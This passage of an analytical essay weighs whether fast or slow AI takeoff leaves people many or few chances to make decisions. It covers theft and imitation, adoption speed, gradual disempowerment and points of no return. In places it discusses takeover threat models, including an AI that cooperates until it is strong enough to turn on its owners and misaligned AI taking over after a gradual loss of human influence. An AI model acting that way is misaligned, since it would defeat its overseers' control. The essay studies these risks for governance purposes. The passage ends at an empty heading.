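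Rivals can try to catch up by theft. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. An AI model is easier to steal in one respect, because it is a file. A thief gets the leader's current model, but not the chips to run it on the same scale. If rivals steal the leader's best model every six months, the leader is never more than six months ahead. That limits its advantage to a factor of 1.7 if growth is threefold a year, but the advantage can still reach a factor of 100 if growth is 10,000-fold a year. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research speeds up enormously, because people and institutions would stay much the same. He is not confident of this, since new AI tools could make spying either easier or harder.

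Imitation also holds leaders back, up to a point. Bostrom notes that a rival who falls too far behind may be unable to use discoveries made at the frontier, even after learning of them. Open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a trained model for anyone to run, make imitation much easier. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public ones. If the gap is six months and capability grows thirtyfold a year, the leaders are ahead by a factor of five or six, which is too little to give them a window to themselves. The true gap is wider because the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. It could widen further if, as Kokotajlo expects, the leaders "go quiet" when progress speeds up.

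### Many decisions at once

If rivals do keep up, a fast takeoff still leaves everyone with a great deal to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life, and Forethought's list of them is long:

- AI systems might take control from people.
- New weapons might include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals.
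- Power might become concentrated in one country, company or person.
- Regimes might use lie detection, unbreakable commitments or a world constitution to fix their values in place.
- Societies would need rules for AI agents and a position on the rights and welfare of digital minds.
- Someone would have to decide who owns resources in space.
- Competition might reward whoever is most reckless about safety or most willing to use blackmail.
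- AI persuasion might damage people's ability to reason together, although AI fact-checking and forecasting could improve it.
- New wealth might reach everyone or only a few.

They add that most of the important developments may be ones that nobody has yet imagined.

In Forethought's thought experiment, a century runs ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

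Few of these challenges depend on takeoff being fast. A world that took fifty years to reach superintelligence would also have to decide who owned the asteroids and whether digital minds could vote. Some challenges, such as the danger from new weapons, might recur for as long as the technology existed, without ever locking in an outcome. Fast takeoff therefore probably leaves the number of windows about the same but groups them into fewer junctures. A parliament that might have spent five years on digital rights and then five on space law would have to do both in the same session, perhaps during a military crisis.

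An early decisive advantage would instead close all the remaining windows at once for everyone but the winner. If one government or company gained control of the world in the third month of a takeoff, digital rights and the ownership of space might both remain undecided for years, but from then on only the winner could decide them. Someone who expects such a winner has reason to put most of their effort into influencing who controls the leading AI project, while someone who expects several rivals to stay level has to prepare for every decision on the list.

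## The case that slow takeoff gives many smaller decisions

If takeoff lasts years or decades, people can watch what an AI system does, respond, and change their response if it works badly. Toby Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made an early version of this case in 2014. They noticed that people argued much more about which speed of takeoff was likely than about which was desirable.

They thought a slow takeoff would improve safety research. Nobody knows what form AGI will take, so work done in advance may prove useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society once AGI looked imminent. Support for safety work might then match support for climate work, and the total amount of work might grow hundreds of times. If each hour became three times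 as useful and people put in 200 times as many hours, the work would be worth 600 times as much, before allowing for diminishing returns. Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2014, so the multiple would be smaller today.

A slow takeoff would also probably leave power divided among several groups. A company that built AGI for profit would want to license copies, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether this was better overall, but it would change the existing balance of power less in the short term. The outcome would also depend less on any one system, because if one AI cooperated until it was strong enough to turn on its owners, other systems would be there to oppose it.

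Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff wherever they could, but aim today's safety research at a fast one, because few others would have time to help if a fast one came. They also suggested that AI that closely imitated the brain could be the better choice, because it might struggle to improve itself, which would slow takeoff. Such AI would be hard to understand, which is normally a reason to avoid building it.

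### Why a weaker version comes first

Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked what would follow from a slow takeoff, while Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that one was likely. It is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so if many people are trying, someone will build that version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Whoever built the better system would face rivals who already had something close to it, so no single step would decide everything.

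Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* supports this with the history of British output, which follows a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. This is better evidence about growth than about lock-in, because total output can rise steadily while particular institutions change abruptly. For example, the curve is also smooth through 1832, when a single act of Parliament changed who could vote.

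Continuity does give people more chances to learn. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each threshold is ten times as high as the last. If each new model is one and a half times as capable as its predecessor, developers will release about six models between one threshold and the next, and regulators can study each of them. If each new model is ten times as capable, regulators can study only one.

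But smooth progress can still be fast. Those six steps take almost three years if developers release a model every six months, but less than six months if they release one every month, and a government that needs a year to act would then miss the window. Christiano expected the transition to take only a few years, and warned that people could easily fail to respond in time unless they prepared. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid takeoff by Kokotajlo and other researchers, also predicts continuous progress. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk by both sides of the debate, the *AI 2027* researchers expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

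Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one project will leap far ahead of everyone else, but a much weaker reason to expect long windows.

### Why adoption might be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect more time even if capability grows quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations restructure around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of those limits.

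Electricity's effect on factory productivity was still hard to find nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let cars learn by crashing. Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

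Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it. In a 2025 restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society, with "many points of leverage" along the way. A legislature that missed the release of a model could still regulate its use in courts, then in banks, then in schools. On this view, lock-in windows depend much more on adoption than on when AI crosses capability thresholds.

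The argument works best for arrangements that require many people's cooperation. A government that wanted AI to enforce its constitution would have to install it in thousands of offices, and officials, judges and voters could object at each stage. But a company could use its best model to plan a coup without having any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. The argument from slow adoption therefore does not cover control of the armed forces, which is among the most important things that could lock in.

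The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome these speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. A more capable AI could not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years, although it might find a way to test the drug without patients.

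They admit in their restatement that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. In the joint statement with the *AI 2027* group, both sides agree that AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within a decade. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. Even if adoption is slow, the public has little chance to respond to a system it does not know exists.

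### How a long period becomes many decisions

A long takeoff creates junctures only if something makes people choose and they can choose again later. Without a reason to choose, a government could spend ten years watching AI spread and never decide anything about it.

An accident can open a window for decisions. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading seems to have contributed. Regulators responded with new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically when prices move too far. The crash opened a window because it exposed a specific problem while the damage was still limited, and because regulators already had authority over the exchanges.

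Staged deployment makes accidents smaller and easier to act on. American regulators let self-driving car companies expand gradually and kept the power to revoke their licences. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. Its owner later decided to shut it down. If Cruise's cars had already carried most of the country's commuters, revoking the licence would have been much harder.

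New technologies used to spread in stages without anyone planning it. In the 1990s, computers were expensive and connections were slow, so most people learned something about the internet before they used it much. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, although Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people still take years to change how they work. Access now expands in stages only if developers or regulators decide that it should.

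A review date forces a decision even when nothing has gone wrong. In a ten-year takeoff, a permanent rule passed at the start gives one decision, while a rule that expires every two years gives five, and each later decision can draw on experience with the previous rule. This matters because early rules may be badly designed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can prematurely freeze business models and forms of organisation, for example by labelling all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk" when some only involve reading scanned forms. But waiting for better evidence is also risky. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early design choices and security protocols will shape later governance, and that the chance to set up good rules may not last. A temporary rule lets a government act early without having to get everything right.

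Scheduled reviews may come too late if AI advances quickly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments also reassess their plans when AI reaches certain milestones, such as completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They add that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

Someone also needs enough power to challenge the earlier decision. If one company ran every hospital's AI, a health minister who disliked its safety record could not easily replace it. With three suppliers, the minister could suspend one and move its work to the other two. Courts, opposition parties and foreign governments can also challenge decisions, but only while they can still penalize whoever ignores them. This is the main reason a slow takeoff needs the several powers Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe, as well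 as more time, to produce many smaller decisions.

These conditions work together only if a government has time to see how one response works before it needs the next. In the earlier calculation, a government with a 12-month response time would have 13 months to do so at threefold annual growth and none at thirtyfold.

### A decision that changed twice

American controls on AI chips show how policy can be revised. In April 2025 the US government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which halted sales. In July, Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and began to judge applications to sell the more powerful H200 individually, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

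The government could change course quickly because it had acted through licensing rules, which the executive branch can alter without a vote in Congress. It also still controlled the chips Nvidia had not yet shipped, and Nvidia had the money and connections to press its objections.

Approving such exports is harder to reverse than refusing them. The Commerce Department can refuse the next application, but it cannot recall chips that are already running in Chinese data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the spread of hardware among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, along with better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett adds that governments might not know when they had passed the point of no return.

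Narayanan and Kapoor's advice raises the same difficulty. They oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, partly because such limits concentrate power and are hard to enforce. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition, including through open releases of models, but stay ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. If an openly released model later proved dangerous, a government could stop encouraging such releases, but nobody could withdraw the copies that thousands of people had already made.

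A slow takeoff gives people many chances to revise decisions only if they avoid irreversible steps early. It also gives them more chances to make a serious mistake, so having more decisions is not automatically safer.

### Whether anyone acts on a warning

Gradualists often expect a limited disaster to make governments cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster may change very little if developers are racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. In its mathematical model, each developer compares the value of leading with the value of following. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

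Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they go first. Each faces the same risk whether it leads or follows, so learning that the catastrophe would be twice as bad gives neither a reason to let the other lead. But if each developer puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%, learning that the catastrophe would be worse makes each more eager to go first, which speeds up the race.

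The cancellation applies when a developer is choosing between going first and going second. If both developers could agree to wait, and each could check that the other was waiting, a more frightening disaster would make the agreement more attractive. According to the paper, a warning could still work if it were severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make developers liable for the damage they cause.

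Narayanan and Kapoor cite precedents in steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. But in each case a government had authority over the companies. No regulator has similar authority over both the United States and China, so a warning that would restrain two American companies might not restrain two countries.

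Public attention alone is also a poor guide to whether anyone will act well. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of public alarm about AI safety a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The September 2026 wave followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and law. Even if those dangers are serious, these alarms differ from the Flash Crash, which showed regulators a particular fault in markets they already supervised.

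Governments may be able to prepare for warnings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes studying which past disasters led to effective change, and asks whether researchers could demonstrate dangerous behaviour convincingly under controlled conditions. A convincing demonstration could open a window without anyone being hurt. It is also best to draft a response before the event, since a government with a bill ready might need three months to act instead of twelve.

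A slow takeoff might produce no obvious warning. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. The danger had a clear threshold, so people knew when they had to decide. The essay's guess, based on very few examples, is that people would halt such a project if there were clear arguments that it was dangerous. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may be more likely to take each small step without carefully evaluating the risk, and people could gradually lose control without any single event that makes them stop.

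## The case that slow takeoff can lock things in without a visible decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary improvements in AI could cause a society to lose control of its institutions without an accident, a coup or a vote, even if people had sensible reasons for adopting each improvement. If so, people living through a slow takeoff might never recognise that this loss of control was about to become permanent.

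### Why institutions serve people

People control companies and governments partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. But institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A factory needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, and a government needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions depend less on people each time AI replaces someone, and that votes and purchases eventually lose their influence too. This could happen even if no AI system sought power.

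Suppose a government replaces 5% of its remaining human staff with AI each year. At first, a strike by civil servants would bring the state to a halt. After 14 years, fewer than half of them would be left, and after 45 years, only a tenth. The law might protect the right to strike throughout, but at some point strikes would stop mattering without parliament ever having voted on it.

In the economy, companies that keep people in jobs AI can do better and more cheaply lose business to companies that don't. Wages become a smaller share of income, so ordinary people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said he expects a pleasant and possibly long early period in which almost everything gets cheaper and people live in comfort while the machine economy grows around them. The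 danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. People would have little reason to see an emergency until then, when they would have little left to bargain with.

Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, beliefs that stopped people from working or feeding themselves tended to disappear along with the people who held them. If AI does the work, such beliefs would do a society much less harm. AI systems might also write most of what people read and become many people's closest companions, which would give them a large influence on which ideas spread.

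The state's need for its citizens may be the most important of the three. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them to produce and to fight. Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison because they depend less on taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper exaggerates poverty in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

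A simple objection is that modern economies already support many people who produce nothing. In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post by Kulveit, one reader asks why they do, and another replies that workers care about their relatives. Retired people also vote, and most of them once worked. But all these explanations come from societies in which a large part of the population is still economically useful. Nobody knows whether law, habit and affection would be enough to keep people supported if almost nobody were economically useful.

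### How the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

People often use one part of society to correct another. Voters can regulate an industry, and journalists can expose a minister. Kulveit and colleagues think these corrections could weaken together. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and media. A public that relies on AI for news and companionship may be more willing to let AI make decisions. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to restrict it.

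*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this loop starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It treats social media as evidence that the loop has already started. That goes too far, since researchers still disagree about how much recommendation algorithms change people's politics.

Governments might fail to interrupt the loop because they are busy with more visible problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which officials repeatedly rescue collapsing industries while people's overall role in the economy shrinks. Elections still take place, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend.

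### Why early steps matter most

A series of small steps can settle an outcome, as in an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red might stand for courts that use AI judges and blue for courts that keep human ones. Each court that switches makes the next switch easier, because lawyers, software and procedures adapt to the new system. Economists call this increasing returns.

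The best forecast of red's final share is always its current share. If the first draw is red, the forecast rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 100 balls, split evenly, another red draw raises the forecast by only half a percentage point. On average, the first draw removes a third of the uncertainty about the final share (measured as variance), the first two remove half, and the first eight remove four-fifths. Yet none of these early draws looks decisive. Even after a red first draw, blue has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the larger share.

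If red's share stays at 60% as the urn fills, its lead becomes steadily harder to reverse:

| Balls in the urn | Red and blue | Chance that blue ends up ahead | Blue balls needed to even the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 8% | 10 |
| 100 | 60 and 40 | 2% | 20 |

A government that could add at most ten blue balls could restore an even split until the urn held 50 balls. Its window would close after the 48th draw, which would look exactly like the 47th. The window would last four years at one draw a month and less than five months at ten draws a month. Slowing the process would lengthen the window but wouldn't make its end any easier to see.

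*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that, in its model, deeper automation makes wealth more concentrated and speeds up the concentration, which leaves less time in which intervention is easy. This result holds when the model ties concentration to the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so it depends on that link being real.

Lock-in through increasing returns can still involve a visible decision. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard. In Britain, Parliament settled the gauge dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. Early track-laying mattered in both countries, but so did these visible events.

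### Lock-in escape velocity

Power can also build on itself. In Forethought's example of lock-in escape velocity, a world government starts with ten secure years and uses each period in power to gain another twice as long. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in each period, however long the period lasts. It then has a 59% chance of surviving the first five periods, which total 310 years. If it faced a 10% risk every decade instead, that chance would be only 4%. With the doubling periods, its chance of surviving 17 of them, or more than a million years, is about one in six. If each period also carried half the risk of the one before, the government would have roughly an 81% chance of never falling.

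Control can expand to cover more things as well as last longer. A group might first secure its own position and later fix particular laws, or the whole world might agree to a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to many more. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that this could happen without anyone having a long-term plan, though the same process could also turn short pauses in AI development into longer ones. Each extension would be easy to justify, since a democratic government might think it reckless to risk a fascist successor, and a fascist government would have the same worry about democrats.

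Slow change also makes a bid for power harder to identify, whereas an AI-enabled coup would leave little doubt about what had happened. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors argues that the slower things move, the less difference there is between grabbing power and growing to avoid being outcompeted, and asks whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

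MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin before the technology for permanent rule exists, and may already have begun. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into its constitution, and those values survive in a modified form. If the country reached superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions around those values, decisions made in the 1780s would have shaped the very long run. But this example is easy to pick out in hindsight, since many later constitutions collapsed within decades and nobody in 1787 could have known whether this one would last.

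MacAskill's main example, the creation of a new world government, does include a visible decision. But people might not realize how long its effects would last, because they would be arguing about who should govern for the next ten years.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a detailed critique of gradual scenarios in August 2026. It focuses on Kulveit and colleagues' paper and on a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička credits both with taking the economy, politics and culture seriously, but thinks they still treat technology as what drives history and people as onlookers.

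Jedlička's most serious complaint is that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes the danger worse. People in them do not organise against AI or fight over it in any way that changes the result. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

Jedlička also thinks the scenarios neglect how people interpret events. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. Fear of AI could similarly change politics before AI itself has changed much else. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting superintelligence and powerful enough to redirect AI development or even prevent superintelligence.

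The critique also faults the scenarios for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's ruling party keeps tight control over companies and public debate. Some people may also become attached to AI companions and defend them politically, while others may come to resent AI as a threat to their freedom.

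The urn shows why the complaint about feedback matters. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn, the urn returns to an even split whatever the early draws were. Weak resistance eventually has the same effect. If each draw adds nine balls of the same colour and one of the opposite colour, the split still tends towards even, but the urn has to grow about 32-fold for a typical lead to halve. Whether resistance prevents lock-in therefore depends on how strong it is and how long it has to act.

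Jedlička's evidence for resistance comes mainly from history, and some of it is discouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the direct effects were short-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. They had leverage because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. The critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but much less reason to think that resistance would succeed.

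### Whether voters, rivals and time would prevent it

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry about political disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Courts can also reverse arrangements that have lasted for decades. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools, which it had in effect permitted since 1896. But when Arkansas resisted, President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to enforce the ruling at a school in Little Rock. A court in a heavily automated state would likewise need AI systems to obey its rulings.

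Duvenaud doubts that votes would be enough. Politicians might promise to protect human jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation without falling behind other countries. He also expects that governments would restrict protest if 30% or 40% of people had the free time to agitate against them. That prediction fits awkwardly with the idea that lock-in can happen without a visible decision, because a crackdown on protest would be visible. By the time it came, though, people might be unable to resist it.

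*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest case that at least some people would stay in control. Even if nobody earned wages, people would own the companies and receive their profits, and they could tax AI systems' earnings. Their spending would influence culture. If developers had solved alignment, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing power. The essay guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

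This reply offers more reassurance that humans would keep control than that lock-in would be avoided. The essay agrees that most people could lose their influence while a small number of owners and officials kept theirs. Markets and elections could gradually stop working for everyone else, so the owners would not have to seize anything, and the result would still be lock-in without a visible decision.

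Competition might stop those owners from keeping their position. MacAskill counts rivalry between people, companies and countries among the main reasons societies have changed. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth, which shows that an early lead can disappear. Duvenaud uses the same history to warn that owning the economy may not protect people once they no longer run it.

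But competition may push people out of decision-making. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will not survive. Companies could then keep overtaking one another while people lost influence in all of them.

The remaining objection is that a gradual process leaves time to respond. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them, so most of the work can wait. Kulveit counters in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that the AI available by then would come from the same economic and political process that was causing the problem, so people could not assume it would represent them faithfully.

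Waiting might also leave people unable to take work back from AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how skills decline when people rely on AI. In the model, skills that fall below a certain level barely recover, because people need some skill to learn more. The paper calls this threshold a hypothesis, since it comes from the equations and nobody has observed it. But practice is an easy precaution, and American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots do more manual flying.

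A "gradual" process isn't necessarily slow, either. One reader of Kulveit's post thinks the whole process could take between a few months and several years. In the LessWrong discussion, the author concedes that faster change would be a good objection to the scenario, which assumes a sustained period in which most people have no jobs. Duvenaud thinks a mixture is most likely, in which people gradually lose some of their influence and then misaligned AI takes over much faster. In that case, the time to respond could end abruptly even though the early changes were slow.

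### Counting windows that nobody sees close

In theory, gradual disempowerment could have many long windows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, the window for control of the courts or the tax system might stay open for decades after AI begins to do most of the work.

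Long windows are useful only if someone notices them. Suppose four windows open one after another over twenty years, each lasting five years, and a government needs a year to decide and act once it has noticed a problem. If it notices each one immediately, it has four chances to act, with four years to spare each time. If it takes eight years to notice each one, it responds nine years after the window opens, which is four years after it has closed. The government then misses all four, even though a window was open throughout the twenty years.

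Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence over the economy, culture and the state to make a decline easier to detect. A legislature could use such a measure to create a visible decision point that the process itself lacks. For example, it could require a vote whenever wages' share of national income fell by another five percentage points.

Choosing the measure of influence would be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and acknowledges that any score depends on judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Each score also describes only the present, so repeated scores could show that people were losing influence but not how long they had left to regain it.

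## The case that the important windows close before takeoff

Takeoff speed matters less if people make the main choices before takeoff begins. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much. That point could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI or world output doubles in four years. Kokotajlo had career plans in mind. A student who needs six years to qualify for work on AI risk needs to consider when that work will stop being useful, which may be long before machines hold political power.

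### Losing influence before losing control

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI but still keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, competitors will soon finish their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The competitors' AI might take years to conquer the world, but by then nobody could stop it.

In another example, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy. Safety research falls behind, and AI earns so much money that opponents can block any slowdown. A political movement founded earlier might have succeeded in slowing AI down. Kokotajlo also imagines AI that is good at persuasion and not much else. The political factions with the most money and data use it so heavily that governments can no longer take AI risk seriously.

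Only the persuasion example clearly comes before takeoff, since the isolated AI is already superhuman and the weaker systems have begun a slow takeoff. The examples therefore give stronger support to the claim that a window can close years before a visible disaster than to the claim that it closes before takeoff. Still, the developer with the isolated AI is helpless mainly because nobody solved alignment or reached an agreement with competitors in earlier years.

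A reader of the essay objected that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do. Suppose a one-kilogram ball is falling and only a net can stop it. If the net breaks above a momentum of 9.8 kilogram-metres per second, the last chance to catch the ball comes one second into the fall. A net twice as strong allows two seconds. Nobody can use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy, because the deadline depends on the net's strength.

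The same reader doubted that people lose their influence over AI on any particular day. In the reader's view, they lost some when OpenAI was founded, and perhaps some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on alignment. Kokotajlo largely agreed. The essay already allowed for control to be lost gradually over several years, and Kokotajlo clarified that the point of no return is when a group loses most of its *present* influence.

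Knowledge usually grows as influence fades, so the best time to act may be somewhere between the first day and the last. Suppose a campaign's influence falls steadily to nothing over ten years, while its chance of working on the right problem rises steadily from 10% to 100%. Its work is most valuable about four and a half years in, when it is worth nearly three times as much as at the start. If its influence ran out in two years and it learned no faster, the best time would be about five months in, and waiting until then would gain it very little.

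### Precedents and the case of space law

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument for leaving almost everything except alignment until later. The argument is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems. They accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But the chance to deal with a problem can disappear long before the problem arrives. A small group might also seize power with AI of intermediate ability, and nobody else could then ask a later superintelligence to undo the coup, because the group would control it.

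Early rules can become precedents. For example, the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, had lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes, so new rules might still apply when companies mine asteroids or send probes to other stars.

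Forethought took the date from a UN document on UNISPACE IV, a proposed summit. Supporters wanted to hold it in Vienna in 2027, the treaty's 60th anniversary, but the UN's space committee has 110 member states and decides everything by consensus. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the committee's June 2026 session ended without agreement on a 2027 summit. Austria had offered a large contribution as host, but there was still a funding shortfall. The committee also failed to adopt its report, so it had no agreed agenda for 2027. Delegates disagreed about the phrase "developing countries", which the United States rejects and China wants to keep.

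According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair noted broad support for a summit and proposed settling its date and funding between sessions through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects. The General Assembly would then consider the result.

A narrower agreement is further along. One of the committee's working groups is drafting principles on the use of space resources. The transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* records a plan for up to six meetings from September 2026, aiming for consensus by 2027. The group published a consolidated draft that September. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) thinks the principles may become the foundations of international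 law on space resources, although they are non-binding and states are still negotiating them.

The window for space law was therefore still open in late 2026 and may stay open well beyond 2027. This makes Forethought's example less urgent than it looked, but it also supports starting early. The committee could not agree on its agenda in a seven-day session, so it is unlikely to write rules for other star systems during a takeoff that lasts a few months.

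Precedents also need someone to enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a grab for space resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore precedents. They are therefore most useful if several countries stay roughly equal in power, which is more likely in a slow takeoff.

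An early agreement can also keep a later window open. Forethought suggests a ban, perhaps temporary, on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System without widespread approval. Countries would then have time to use superintelligence to work out how to share other star systems before anyone claimed them.

### Choosing people in advance

A fast takeoff could happen within a single political term, so the politicians and chief executives in charge when it begins may still be in charge when it ends. Some would use superintelligence for everyone's benefit, while others would use it to stay in power or impose an ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that voters and company boards can influence the outcome now by choosing responsible leaders, but may find it much harder to replace leaders later.

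Leaders also need time to learn. If people stay in control, they will make enormous decisions based partly on what they knew before takeoff, and their beliefs may not change fast enough once it begins. A president who distrusted AI advice might reject a correct warning. Access to AI can also be slow to arrange. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models, and governments would have to change their purchasing and security rules to fix this.

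### Bargains before anyone has won

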